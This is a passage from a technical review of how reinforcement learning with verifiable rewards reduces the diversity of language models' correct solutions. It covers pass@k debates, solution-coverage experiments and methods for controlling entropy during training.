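These shares are uncertain. Calculating them from the paper's average distances for the base and final Think models gives about 5% on IFEval, 30% in mathematics and 35% on MBPP. The HumanEval figure is especially uncertain because the paper lists the base model's accuracy there as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, and either accuracy leaves few correct programs from which to measure the starting diversity.

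Fiction has no correct answers, but stories still differ in quality. On a set of story prompts, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in both final models, yet a language model judge preferred the final models' stories in 97% of comparisons with the base model. The final models are therefore better for a reader who wants one good story, but may not be for an editor who wants a varied collection.

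The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering was reducing diversity. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning block, and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. Their figures support this for mathematics and programming, but not for summarisation, where the distance roughly doubled on two of the three benchmarks, from 0.161 to 0.323 and from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse. On the second benchmark, the judge's preference for the model's summary over a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%.

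### ModeBench before and after training

The tests against human labels showed that embedding distance is a poor measure of whether a model has lost ways of solving a problem. ModeBench avoids this weakness because its checker identifies the solution mode. d'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench to measure PCMD immediately before and after RLVR.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of the benchmark's five kinds of problem, with 384 training problems and eight passes through them. For each kind, they used three training objectives, namely GRPO; Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested on 128 new problems, sampling 32 responses per problem at temperature 1.

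PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and objective. Before training, the model could solve 73 of the 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22. Dr. GRPO also raised the share of correct responses in all five problem types, so the narrowing did not come from a general drop in accuracy.

The result also held in a stricter test with two kinds of problem and three models of different sizes. The researchers drew 64 new responses per problem and kept only the problems with at least two correct responses both before and after training, which removes the distortion from newly solved problems. PCMD fell in all six combinations of problem type and model, and in each of the 30 individual runs.

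Across GRPO and Dr. GRPO, average PCMD fell by about 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 51–65% in models with one and three billion. In the smallest model's programming runs, each set of eight responses contained 7.99 different texts on average before training, and all eight were identical afterward.

This is the clearest evidence here that RLVR can itself concentrate correct answers, because the comparison has the right starting point, repeated runs and an explicit rule for modes. But the conditions also favour collapse, because the models are small, trained repeatedly on a few hundred similar problems, and prompted to answer without any reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that narrow training data speeds up the loss of entropy, so the percentages may not carry over to a large model with varied data. The paper's own method, Re:Max, preserved more modes by rehearsing stored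 solutions, so the loss is not inevitable even under these conditions.

### Low diversity in released models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven models through their providers' services, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each model answered 1,920 problems eight times. All seven solved nearly every problem on four of the five tasks, but their average PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which corresponds to between 1.17 and 1.47 effective modes. A value of 1.47 is what a model would score if it gave one solution 80% of the time and a second one 20% of the time.

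Drawing more samples did not help much. In 512 attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found on average 2.5 of the roughly six valid colourings of the easiest graphs. In the hardest version of the programming task, it found 1.3 of roughly 355 known modes.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the concentration, because the test has no checkpoint from before that stage. The models could have narrowed during supervised fine-tuning, as Olmo 3 Think did, or through DPO. Even the base models might have strongly preferred one solution. Comparing these systems with small open models doesn't identify the cause either, because the small models also differ in pretraining, size and much else.

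The scores also depend on the prompt. On equation-solving problems of medium difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol used a single mode in 512 attempts. In a follow-up on 16 such problems, the researchers removed guidance about how to solve them from the prompt, and the model produced 0.87 more modes per eight correct responses. The guidance was therefore responsible for at least part of the original concentration on one mode.

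Switching off explicit reasoning raised diversity, as measured by PCMD, from 0.154 to 0.364 in Grok 4.3 but lowered it from 0.226 to 0.145 in GPT-5.6 Sol. A user can infer from a low score that repeated sampling under these conditions will produce few alternatives, but the developer would have to test the earlier checkpoints to find the cause.

### Mazes, reasoning steps and recommendations

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR makes only a model's wording less varied, or also its choice of reasoning steps. They first distilled Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B base models by fine-tuning them on reasoning from a stronger model. They then applied RLVR to the resulting checkpoints, so each distilled model could be compared with its own RLVR-trained version.

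To compare the checkpoints on identical text, they collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems and used a language model to merge steps with the same meaning. The result is a tree for each problem, with branches where solutions diverge. At a branch, they gave the model the solution so far and two possible continuations, and computed the average log-probability per token of each, $S_1$ and $S_2$. They then turned these into a preference and took its entropy:

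$$p_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}, \qquad H = -p_1\ln p_1 - (1-p_1)\ln(1-p_1)$$

This entropy was lower after RLVR than after distillation alone in nearly every case. It fell for continuations with different meanings as well as for rewordings. The measure is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size, because averaging over tokens obscures how strongly the model prefers one continuation. If two 50-token continuations average −0.3 and −0.5 nats per token, $H$ is 0.688, close to the maximum of 0.693, even though the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first as the second. Saha and colleagues therefore also sampled continuations directly, and found fewer distinct branches after RLVR.

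A parallel test used mazes, where a move is either legal or not and rewording can't be mistaken for exploration. The models first learned from 30,000 worked solutions, then trained with RLVR on 12,000 mazes. After RLVR, they explored fewer routes but broke the rules less often and backtracked better. In mathematics, models also recovered better from distracting steps after RLVR.

Recommendation systems show a similar trade-off for a different reason. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that predict the next item a user will choose. The usual measure, hit@K, is the share of cases in which that item is among the first $K$ candidates. Reinforcement learning improved hit@K over the SFT model at small $K$ but lowered it for $K$ in the hundreds on all five datasets.

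The researchers attribute the loss to incomplete labels. The data record only one next item per user, so training penalises every other candidate the model samples, including many that similar users choose. Adding a loss term that preserves the SFT model's ordering of unsampled items restored performance on long lists to the SFT level and kept the gains at the top. In ModeBench, correct alternatives also disappear, even though they all earn the same reward.

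### Recorded cases

In the table, "distance" means embedding distance, and changes in points are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Case | Diversity measure | Change in success | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, Kirk and colleagues | Variety per input and across inputs | Better on inputs unlike the training data | Fell on both |
| Pythia, SFT to GRPO, Tomihari | First-token entropy; semantic and style distance | Reward rose | Fell |
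| Reasoning models, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* | pass@k, an indirect measure | pass@1 rose during SFT | Fell during SFT; RL did not restore it |
| Olmo 3 Think, SFT stage | Distance, 15 tasks | GSM8K 56% → 92% | −62 points |
| Olmo 3 Think, RL stage | Distance, 15 tasks | GSM8K 85% → 93% | +4 points |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, RL stage | Distance, 15 tasks | GSM8K 77% → 80% | −5 points, mostly from GSM8K |
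| Exception: Olmo 3 Instruct, RL stage, geometry | Distance among correct outputs | 23% → 43% | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Distance, 15 tasks | GSM8K 56% → 50–61% | −7 points |
| Exception: RL-Zero for instructions, IFEval | Distance among correct outputs | 45% → 60% | 0.333 → 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-3B on ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues | PCMD | More correct responses in all five kinds of problem under Dr. GRPO | Fell in 14 of 15 comparisons |
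| Distillation to RLVR, Saha and colleagues | Preference entropy; number of sampled branches | Fewer illegal maze moves; better recovery from distractions | Fell on both |
| Recommenders, SFT to RL | hit@K for $K$ in the hundreds | Better at small $K$ | Fell on all five datasets |

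## Judging whether a narrower model has lost abilities

When a model stops producing a solution after training, it may have lost the ability to produce it, or it may still be able to but rarely start on that approach. It may also have only ever found the solution by luck. These cases look the same in a small set of samples, and researchers disagree about which is most common after reinforcement learning.

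### The argument that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and adds no new abilities. They count a problem as within a model's reach if any of several hundred attempts succeeds. If training had added abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get. Much of the later work responds to this paper.

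They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using six mathematics benchmarks and 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

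They also trained the seven-billion-parameter model themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, new problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
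| 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. At step 150, pass@256 on MATH500 was a point above the base model's. Five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried also scored above the base model, by similar or smaller margins. So the base model doesn't always score higher at large $k$, and the size of its lead depends on how long training continues.

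Two further tests strengthen their case. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed above its base model's at every $k$, so the method can detect new abilities when a teacher supplies them. In the second, they raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

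The two models also solve mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. The base model also assigned high probability per token to the RL-trained model's responses, but this is weaker evidence because the check covered only two problems.

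### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This favours the base model, because its varied guesses are more likely to include the correct answer by chance than those of a narrower model that keeps repeating one wrong answer.

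Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes guess without working. They then found valid solutions for 5 of the base model's 6 hardest problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and for 4 of the RL-trained model's 6. Programming problems provide a separate check, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

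Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, though it could easily decide a comparison on a small benchmark. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Its evidence is a Qwen3-14B run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the crossover may depend on one problem.

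### Updates on problems the model already solves

According to a reply from June 2026, pass@256 does fall, but because of overtraining, meaning continued updates on problems where the model has nothing left to gain. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, and the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 is already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further updates can make the successful solution more frequent, but they can't noticeably raise pass@256 on that problem. They can lower it on other problems by concentrating the policy on the trajectories it already samples most often.

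The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per epoch (one pass through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, which made up three-quarters of the training time, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The weak step in the argument is treating one success in eight attempts as a success rate of 1/8. A problem with a true success rate of 0.005 produces at least one success in eight attempts 3.9% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 0.72. If half the training problems had this success rate and half had a rate of 0.3, about one in six of the problems with exactly one success would come from the harder half. An update is most useful on these harder problems, since doubling their success rate to 0.01 raises pass@256 to 0.92. The argument is much more reliable after two successes, because the harder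 problems would produce two in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts.

The opposite error, judging a problem to be out of reach because eight attempts all failed, is more common. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.05, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time, even though its pass@256 is almost exactly 1.

The researchers who studied overtraining also tracked individual problems on AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. It also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

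Many of these changes are noise. If a model's success rate hasn't changed and a problem has $c$ successes across two batches of 256, the chance that all of them fall in one particular batch is about $2^{-c}$, or 50% for one success and 3% for five. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five correct attempts after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. Resampling an unchanged model would produce such gains and losses equally often, which means that much of the loss is real. The three gains, out of nearly a thousand problems, could still be chance.

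An intervention gives better evidence that the choice of problems matters. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Updating only on problems with more successes could produce progressively larger declines. Ordinary GRPO would do nothing when every attempt fails, but this variant gives each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes it less likely. Training on the failed problems therefore never reinforced a correct solution. Pass@256 rose because probability moved away from failed attempts, which looks more like a wider search through what the model could already write than like learning a new method.

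Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k. It starts by treating every success rate $p$ as equally likely, updates on $m$ successes in $n$ attempts, and averages the slope of pass@k, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The result is

$$u(m) = \frac{k\,(n+1)!\,(n+k-1-m)!}{(n+k)!\,(n-m)!}$$

With $n = 8$ and $k = 16$, the weights are 6.00 for no successes, 2.09 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. The method skips problems with four or more successes. It is more conservative than the argument behind it, because it still trains on problems with a single success.

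It was the only method tested whose pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. On MATH-500 it reached 96.6%, against 96.2% for the base model and 93.0% for GRPO, but its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5%. The largest gain in pass@256, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems, and each method had only one training run. Stopping training early is a simpler remedy. In a related run, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

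### A task where every solution is known

Neither side of this dispute can list the solutions a model is missing. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A solver can list every solution. They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. For example, "4 ×" is one opening for the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 with a target of 24.

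One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, which uses a second trained network for the baseline, and also examined a public GRPO run. Solution coverage is the share of all known solutions that appear in 320 samples.

| Run and step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
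| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

From step 50 to step 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two-thirds. Coverage also fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems that both checkpoints solved, so failures on hard problems don't fully explain the drop. Whether the final policy has lost reach also depends on the baseline, since it has less than the step-50 policy but more than the untrained model, which produced correctly formatted answers less than 3% of the time.

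To find out whether the model could still produce the missing solutions, Zhou and Li wrote the opening for it and let it continue. At step 275, supplying an opening raised completion within the chosen family of solutions from 0.018 to 0.212. Some of this increase is automatic because the opening already places the attempt in the right family, so a fairer baseline is 0.070, the share of possible continuations that would reach the target. Completion from the same kind of prompt was 0.113 at step 50, so the policy had become better at completing these solutions even though it had mostly stopped starting them on its own.

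Between steps 25 and 275, the log-probability of known solutions also fell most in the opening, by 4.50 nats per token before the first operation compared with 0.28 after it. The opening accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop. This is the self-reinforcing dynamic described earlier, observed at the first decision in a trajectory.

When given the opening, the policy can still often finish routes from families it once used regularly, but it rarely finishes routes from other unused families. Its completion rate was 0.529 for 28 families that it had used at step 50 but never chose in 320 samples at step 275, and 0.087 for a broader set of 276 unused families. On problems with four numbers, which leave more arithmetic to do, the rate was only 0.049, compared with 0.013 for the reference.

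The hardest cases are 33 problems that the policy solved at step 50 but not at step 275, even in 2,048 attempts. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into the policy's own failed attempts at these problems, 23% of continuations reached a valid solution, compared with 12% when the policy resumed from the same point without the opening. In its ordinary attempts, the policy never produced a readable answer to any of the 33, so its losses included the ability to finish in the required format.

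They also tried to bring back missing solutions without supplying any. The comparison covers 100 problems with 64 attempts each.

| Change to the step-275 policy | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Mix step-50 weights into layers 20–28 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the attempts from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

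Mixing in the earlier weights raised coverage by 37% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Splitting the attempts between two checkpoints recovered more coverage but lowered pass@1 considerably. Both remedies require an early checkpoint, which is a good reason to save several during a run.

Countdown needs very little calculation after the opening, so the results may not carry over to long solutions. Zhou and Li partially checked this on ordinary mathematics. They gave an RL-trained model first calculations that its base model had used but the trained model no longer produced. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

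### Solutions that only the trained model finds

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against the view that training only sharpens. It compares a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of programs with the same model after reinforcement learning, on 300 problems with up to 256 attempts each. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only 1 that the starting model solved, a difference too large to be chance. With 256 attempts, the starting model reached 85.7%, less than the RL-trained model reached with 8. But the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model would probably solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

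Other studies with positive results gave the starting model far fewer attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent learned to answer questions that its starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 3% of the time would still fail 16 times in a row 61% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to answer many of these questions occasionally. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to base models partway through pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32, but 32 attempts are also too few to show that the starting model could not solve a problem.

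The reward can determine whether a rare behaviour survives. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a Qwen3-1.7B model initially produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when it rewarded only complete successes, but raised the rate to nearly 50% when it also rewarded partial progress. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model probably had this behaviour before training, since a success rate of 0.5% already gives a pass@256 of 0.72, although the paper presents the result as learning a new behaviour.

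Training length may reconcile some of these findings. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning straight from its base model. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The Countdown run also gained reach early, then lost much of it. At least part of that early gain was due to the untrained model's poor formatting, and an early rise in any run that starts from a base model should be checked for the same cause.

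Follow-up tests on individual problems provide counter-evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the untrained model was already right on 23.5% of single attempts at these 29.

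*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) uses a more demanding test, comparing 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from at eight attempts per problem. Yang examined 121 physics results in which only the RL-trained model had succeeded. With 56 more attempts, the starting models solved 87 of them. Another 22 disappeared when Yang generated new samples, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3 real gains. A separate check of 23 cases, without resampling, found 2 more. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, new solutions added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1, after subtracting those that only the starting model found.

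Yang also shows how a token limit can make a trained model seem to have gained an ability. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models often ran out of tokens before finishing, and differences in how often a model finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Anyone who finds that only the trained model solves a problem should give the starting model a longer limit before concluding that the ability is new.

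On this evidence, reinforcement learning can make a problem solvable in practice when hundreds of attempts by the starting model would have failed. Evidence that the starting model had no realistic chance of finding the solution is much rarer. The difference may not matter to someone who can run only 16 attempts, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether further training will succeed, because training can't reinforce a solution that the policy never samples.

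### Three verdicts and a test for each

| Verdict | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is gone | Sample the trained model thousands of times, then supply correct openings of increasing length | The earlier checkpoint succeeded repeatedly, but the trained model fails even with substantial help |
| The ability is present but the model rarely starts it | Supply a short correct opening, and compare it with an unworkable opening and with none | Success is well above both controls |
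| The ability was never reliable | Draw a new batch from the earlier checkpoint and read the working behind its correct answers | Successes are very rare in the new batch, or the working is invalid |

The last test should come first, because a lucky success doesn't show that the model had an ability to lose. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a later batch with no successes is hardly evidence of change. Five or more successes is a reasonable threshold for deciding that the model had the ability. The new batch matters because choosing problems on which a model happened to do well exaggerates its ability.

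Sampling alone can't establish that an ability is gone. Zero successes in 2,048 attempts rule out only success rates above about 0.15%, so most of the evidence has to come from whether the model can finish a solution when given its opening. The opening must not reveal the rest of the solution. When Zhou and Li took openings from the policy's own successful attempts, cut just after the first operation of the final answer, the completion rate was 99.9%, because the earlier reasoning already contained the plan. They therefore used openings written by a solver and checked that nobody could read the remaining steps from them.

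By these standards, the policy hasn't entirely lost the ability to solve the 33 lost Countdown problems, but it needs help to solve them. The 32 well-supported losses in the overtraining study are real declines, but nobody has supplied openings for those problems, so either of the first two verdicts could apply. The same is true of the 175 problems that ProRL stopped solving in the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

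## Controlling entropy during training

When a run starts to lose solutions, the simplest response is to change the training so that entropy stops falling. Most methods for this need no labels for solution modes, so they are easy to add to a run. But they also don't check which outputs are correct alternatives, so the entropy they preserve may come from differences in wording or from mistakes.

### A bonus for entropy

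The traditional method adds average token entropy to the training objective $J$:

$$J' = J + \alpha\,\bar{h}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to set. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two values. The policy still converged early at 0.001, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40 and the policy wrote mostly meaningless text. Xu and colleagues used 0.01 on the same base model, and entropy ran out of control only after about 400 steps. Jiang and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit, which itself increases entropy, so a coefficient that suits one training recipe may not suit another. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the right value also depends on the training data.

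Jiang and colleagues blame the size of the vocabulary. Suppose two sensible tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second adds 0.021 nats of entropy. Spreading that percentage point evenly over 100,000 other tokens instead adds 0.170 nats, eight times as much. If this happened at every position, a 1,000-token response would contain about ten random tokens.

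An entropy bonus can raise average accuracy while lowering pass@32. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the run with the bonus had an average accuracy of 47.8%, against 45.5% for ordinary GRPO, but it had the lowest pass@32 of seven methods on all four benchmarks they tested. On AIME 2024, its pass@32 was 50.1%, against 59.8% for GRPO.

### A bonus with a target

The Skywork recipe sets a target entropy $\delta$ and adjusts the coefficient during the run. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, the coefficient at step $k$ is $c_k$ if entropy is below the target and zero otherwise. Then $c_k$ rises by a fixed increment if entropy was below the target, and falls by the same amount if it wasn't. With a target of 0.20, an increment of 0.001 and a starting value of 0.003, three steps might look like this:

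| Step | Entropy | Coefficient applied | Next value of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The target is only a floor, since the rule does not lower entropy that is too high. The rule also reacts late, so entropy can fall well below the target before the bonus is strong enough to stop the fall, as happened in the run that held entropy near 0.37 nats. A large increment can then make entropy overshoot the target.

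*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compares a constant coefficient with an adaptive one. With the constant coefficient, entropy and response length rose sharply partway through training and the policy repeated its reasoning. The adaptive coefficient kept both entropy and length under control. Test scores were similar, so the benefit was more stable training and shorter responses.

### A bonus on selected tokens

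SIREN, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, limits where the bonus applies:

1. At each position, keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, rescale them, and compute the entropy of that set.
2. In each trajectory, keep only the positions where this entropy is highest.
3. Average the entropy over these positions, and penalise the squared difference between this average and its value at the start of training.

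The settings are $p$, the share of positions to keep, and the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer among 8 or 32 samples is correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Fixed bonus of 0.001 | 44.5% | 49.2% |
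| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| SIREN without the anchor in step 3 | 30.6% | 44.3% |
| Only the anchor | 43.6% | 52.3% |

Without the anchor, entropy still rose too far, even with a coefficient of 0.0001. Restricting the bonus to sensible tokens at uncertain positions therefore didn't prevent an entropy explosion, which suggests that vocabulary size is only part of the cause. Anchoring entropy to a set level seems to matter more.

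SIREN also can't restore entropy at a position where it has already collapsed. If $p$ is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that token, so the set's entropy is zero and the penalty has no effect there.

### A higher upper clipping limit

Clip-Higher, from *DAPO*, raises the upper clipping limit, $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, by increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit unchanged because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

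$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is the setting to tune. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several values on Qwen3-8B-Base. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% at 0.20, 34.9% at 0.22, 34.2% at 0.24, 40.6% at 0.26 and 39.7% at 0.28. The benchmark has 30 problems, too few to distinguish the last two results.

Clip-Higher has no entropy target, so entropy can drift upwards. Xu and colleagues point out that it also has no effect when training makes only one update per batch. The old and new probabilities are then the same, so no token reaches a clipping limit.

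ADAPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, adds a target, which is the initial entropy. It starts with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28, multiplies it by 1.05 whenever entropy is below the target and by 0.95 whenever it is above, and keeps it between 0.20 and 0.32. Three consecutive low entropy readings are enough to raise $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.28 to its maximum.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the limits depend on each token's probability and changes them on a schedule. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this schedule averaged 56.1% over six benchmarks, against 53.6% for Clip-Higher. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 47.4%, slightly below Clip-Higher's 47.8%, and a schedule that lets entropy oscillate did best. The schedule therefore needs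 tuning for each model.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely, so Cui and colleagues restrain the updates on a few such tokens. They score each token $i$ in a batch by

$$c_i = \left(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \bar{A}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov randomly picks a small share of the tokens whose scores fall within a set range and drops them from the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and adds a KL penalty that keeps them close to the policy that generated the batch. The settings are the share of tokens, plus the range for Clip-Cov and the strength of the penalty for KL-Cov. The share can be tiny. In an agent's training run, *What Broke & Why* used 0.0002, or two tokens in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 5, and entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to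 0.64.

Cui and colleagues published these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open training library:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov's gain over GRPO is 6.4 points at 32 billion parameters but 2.0 at 7 billion. It is also uncertain whether KL-Cov or Clip-Cov does better at 7 billion, because the averages in the table are not the plain means of the seven scores on the same page. By plain means, Clip-Cov leads 41.7 to 41.1.

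Some of the gains from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may be available without either method. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with eight updates per batch scored 45.5%, Clip-Cov 50.7% and KL-Cov 50.5%. But GRPO with one update per batch, and a higher learning rate to compensate, scored 50.1%, even though its entropy still collapsed.

Clip-Cov can also fail outright. When Yu and colleagues used it to train a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses ran to the token limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and most updates contained no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

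### Rebalancing the updates

Positive-Advantage Reweighting, from Jin and colleagues, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, because training on these tokens causes most of the entropy loss. The version with a target entropy starts $\lambda$ at 0, then at each step lowers it by 0.05 if entropy is below the target and raises it by 0.05 otherwise. With a target of 0.2, final entropy was 0.19.

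A low $\lambda$ may also stop the policy from reinforcing what works. Mean accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher than with GRPO (45.7% against 45.0%), but accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.4% to 6.9%. Other runs that kept entropy high had similar drops on LiveCodeBench, so the reweighting itself may not be the cause.

On-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If $I$ is the total predicted increase in a batch and $D$ the total predicted decrease, it computes

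$$\lambda = \frac{D - I}{D + I}$$

and multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$. With $D = 3$ and $I = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. There is no coefficient to tune, and the method works with one update per batch. It scored 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 50.1% for GRPO with one update per batch, and entropy stayed steady.

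The reason for the gain is unclear. Xu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ averaged about 0.001 over training, which would change the typical update by only 0.1%. They also report that fixing $\lambda$ at 0.001 improved on GRPO with one update per batch, but the baseline scores in that comparison match those of GRPO with eight updates. In their main results, GRPO with one update per batch scored 50.1%, slightly above the 49.8% for fixed $\lambda$. The predicted changes in entropy also come from a simplified model in which every token has its own independent logit, so balancing them may not balance the actual changes.

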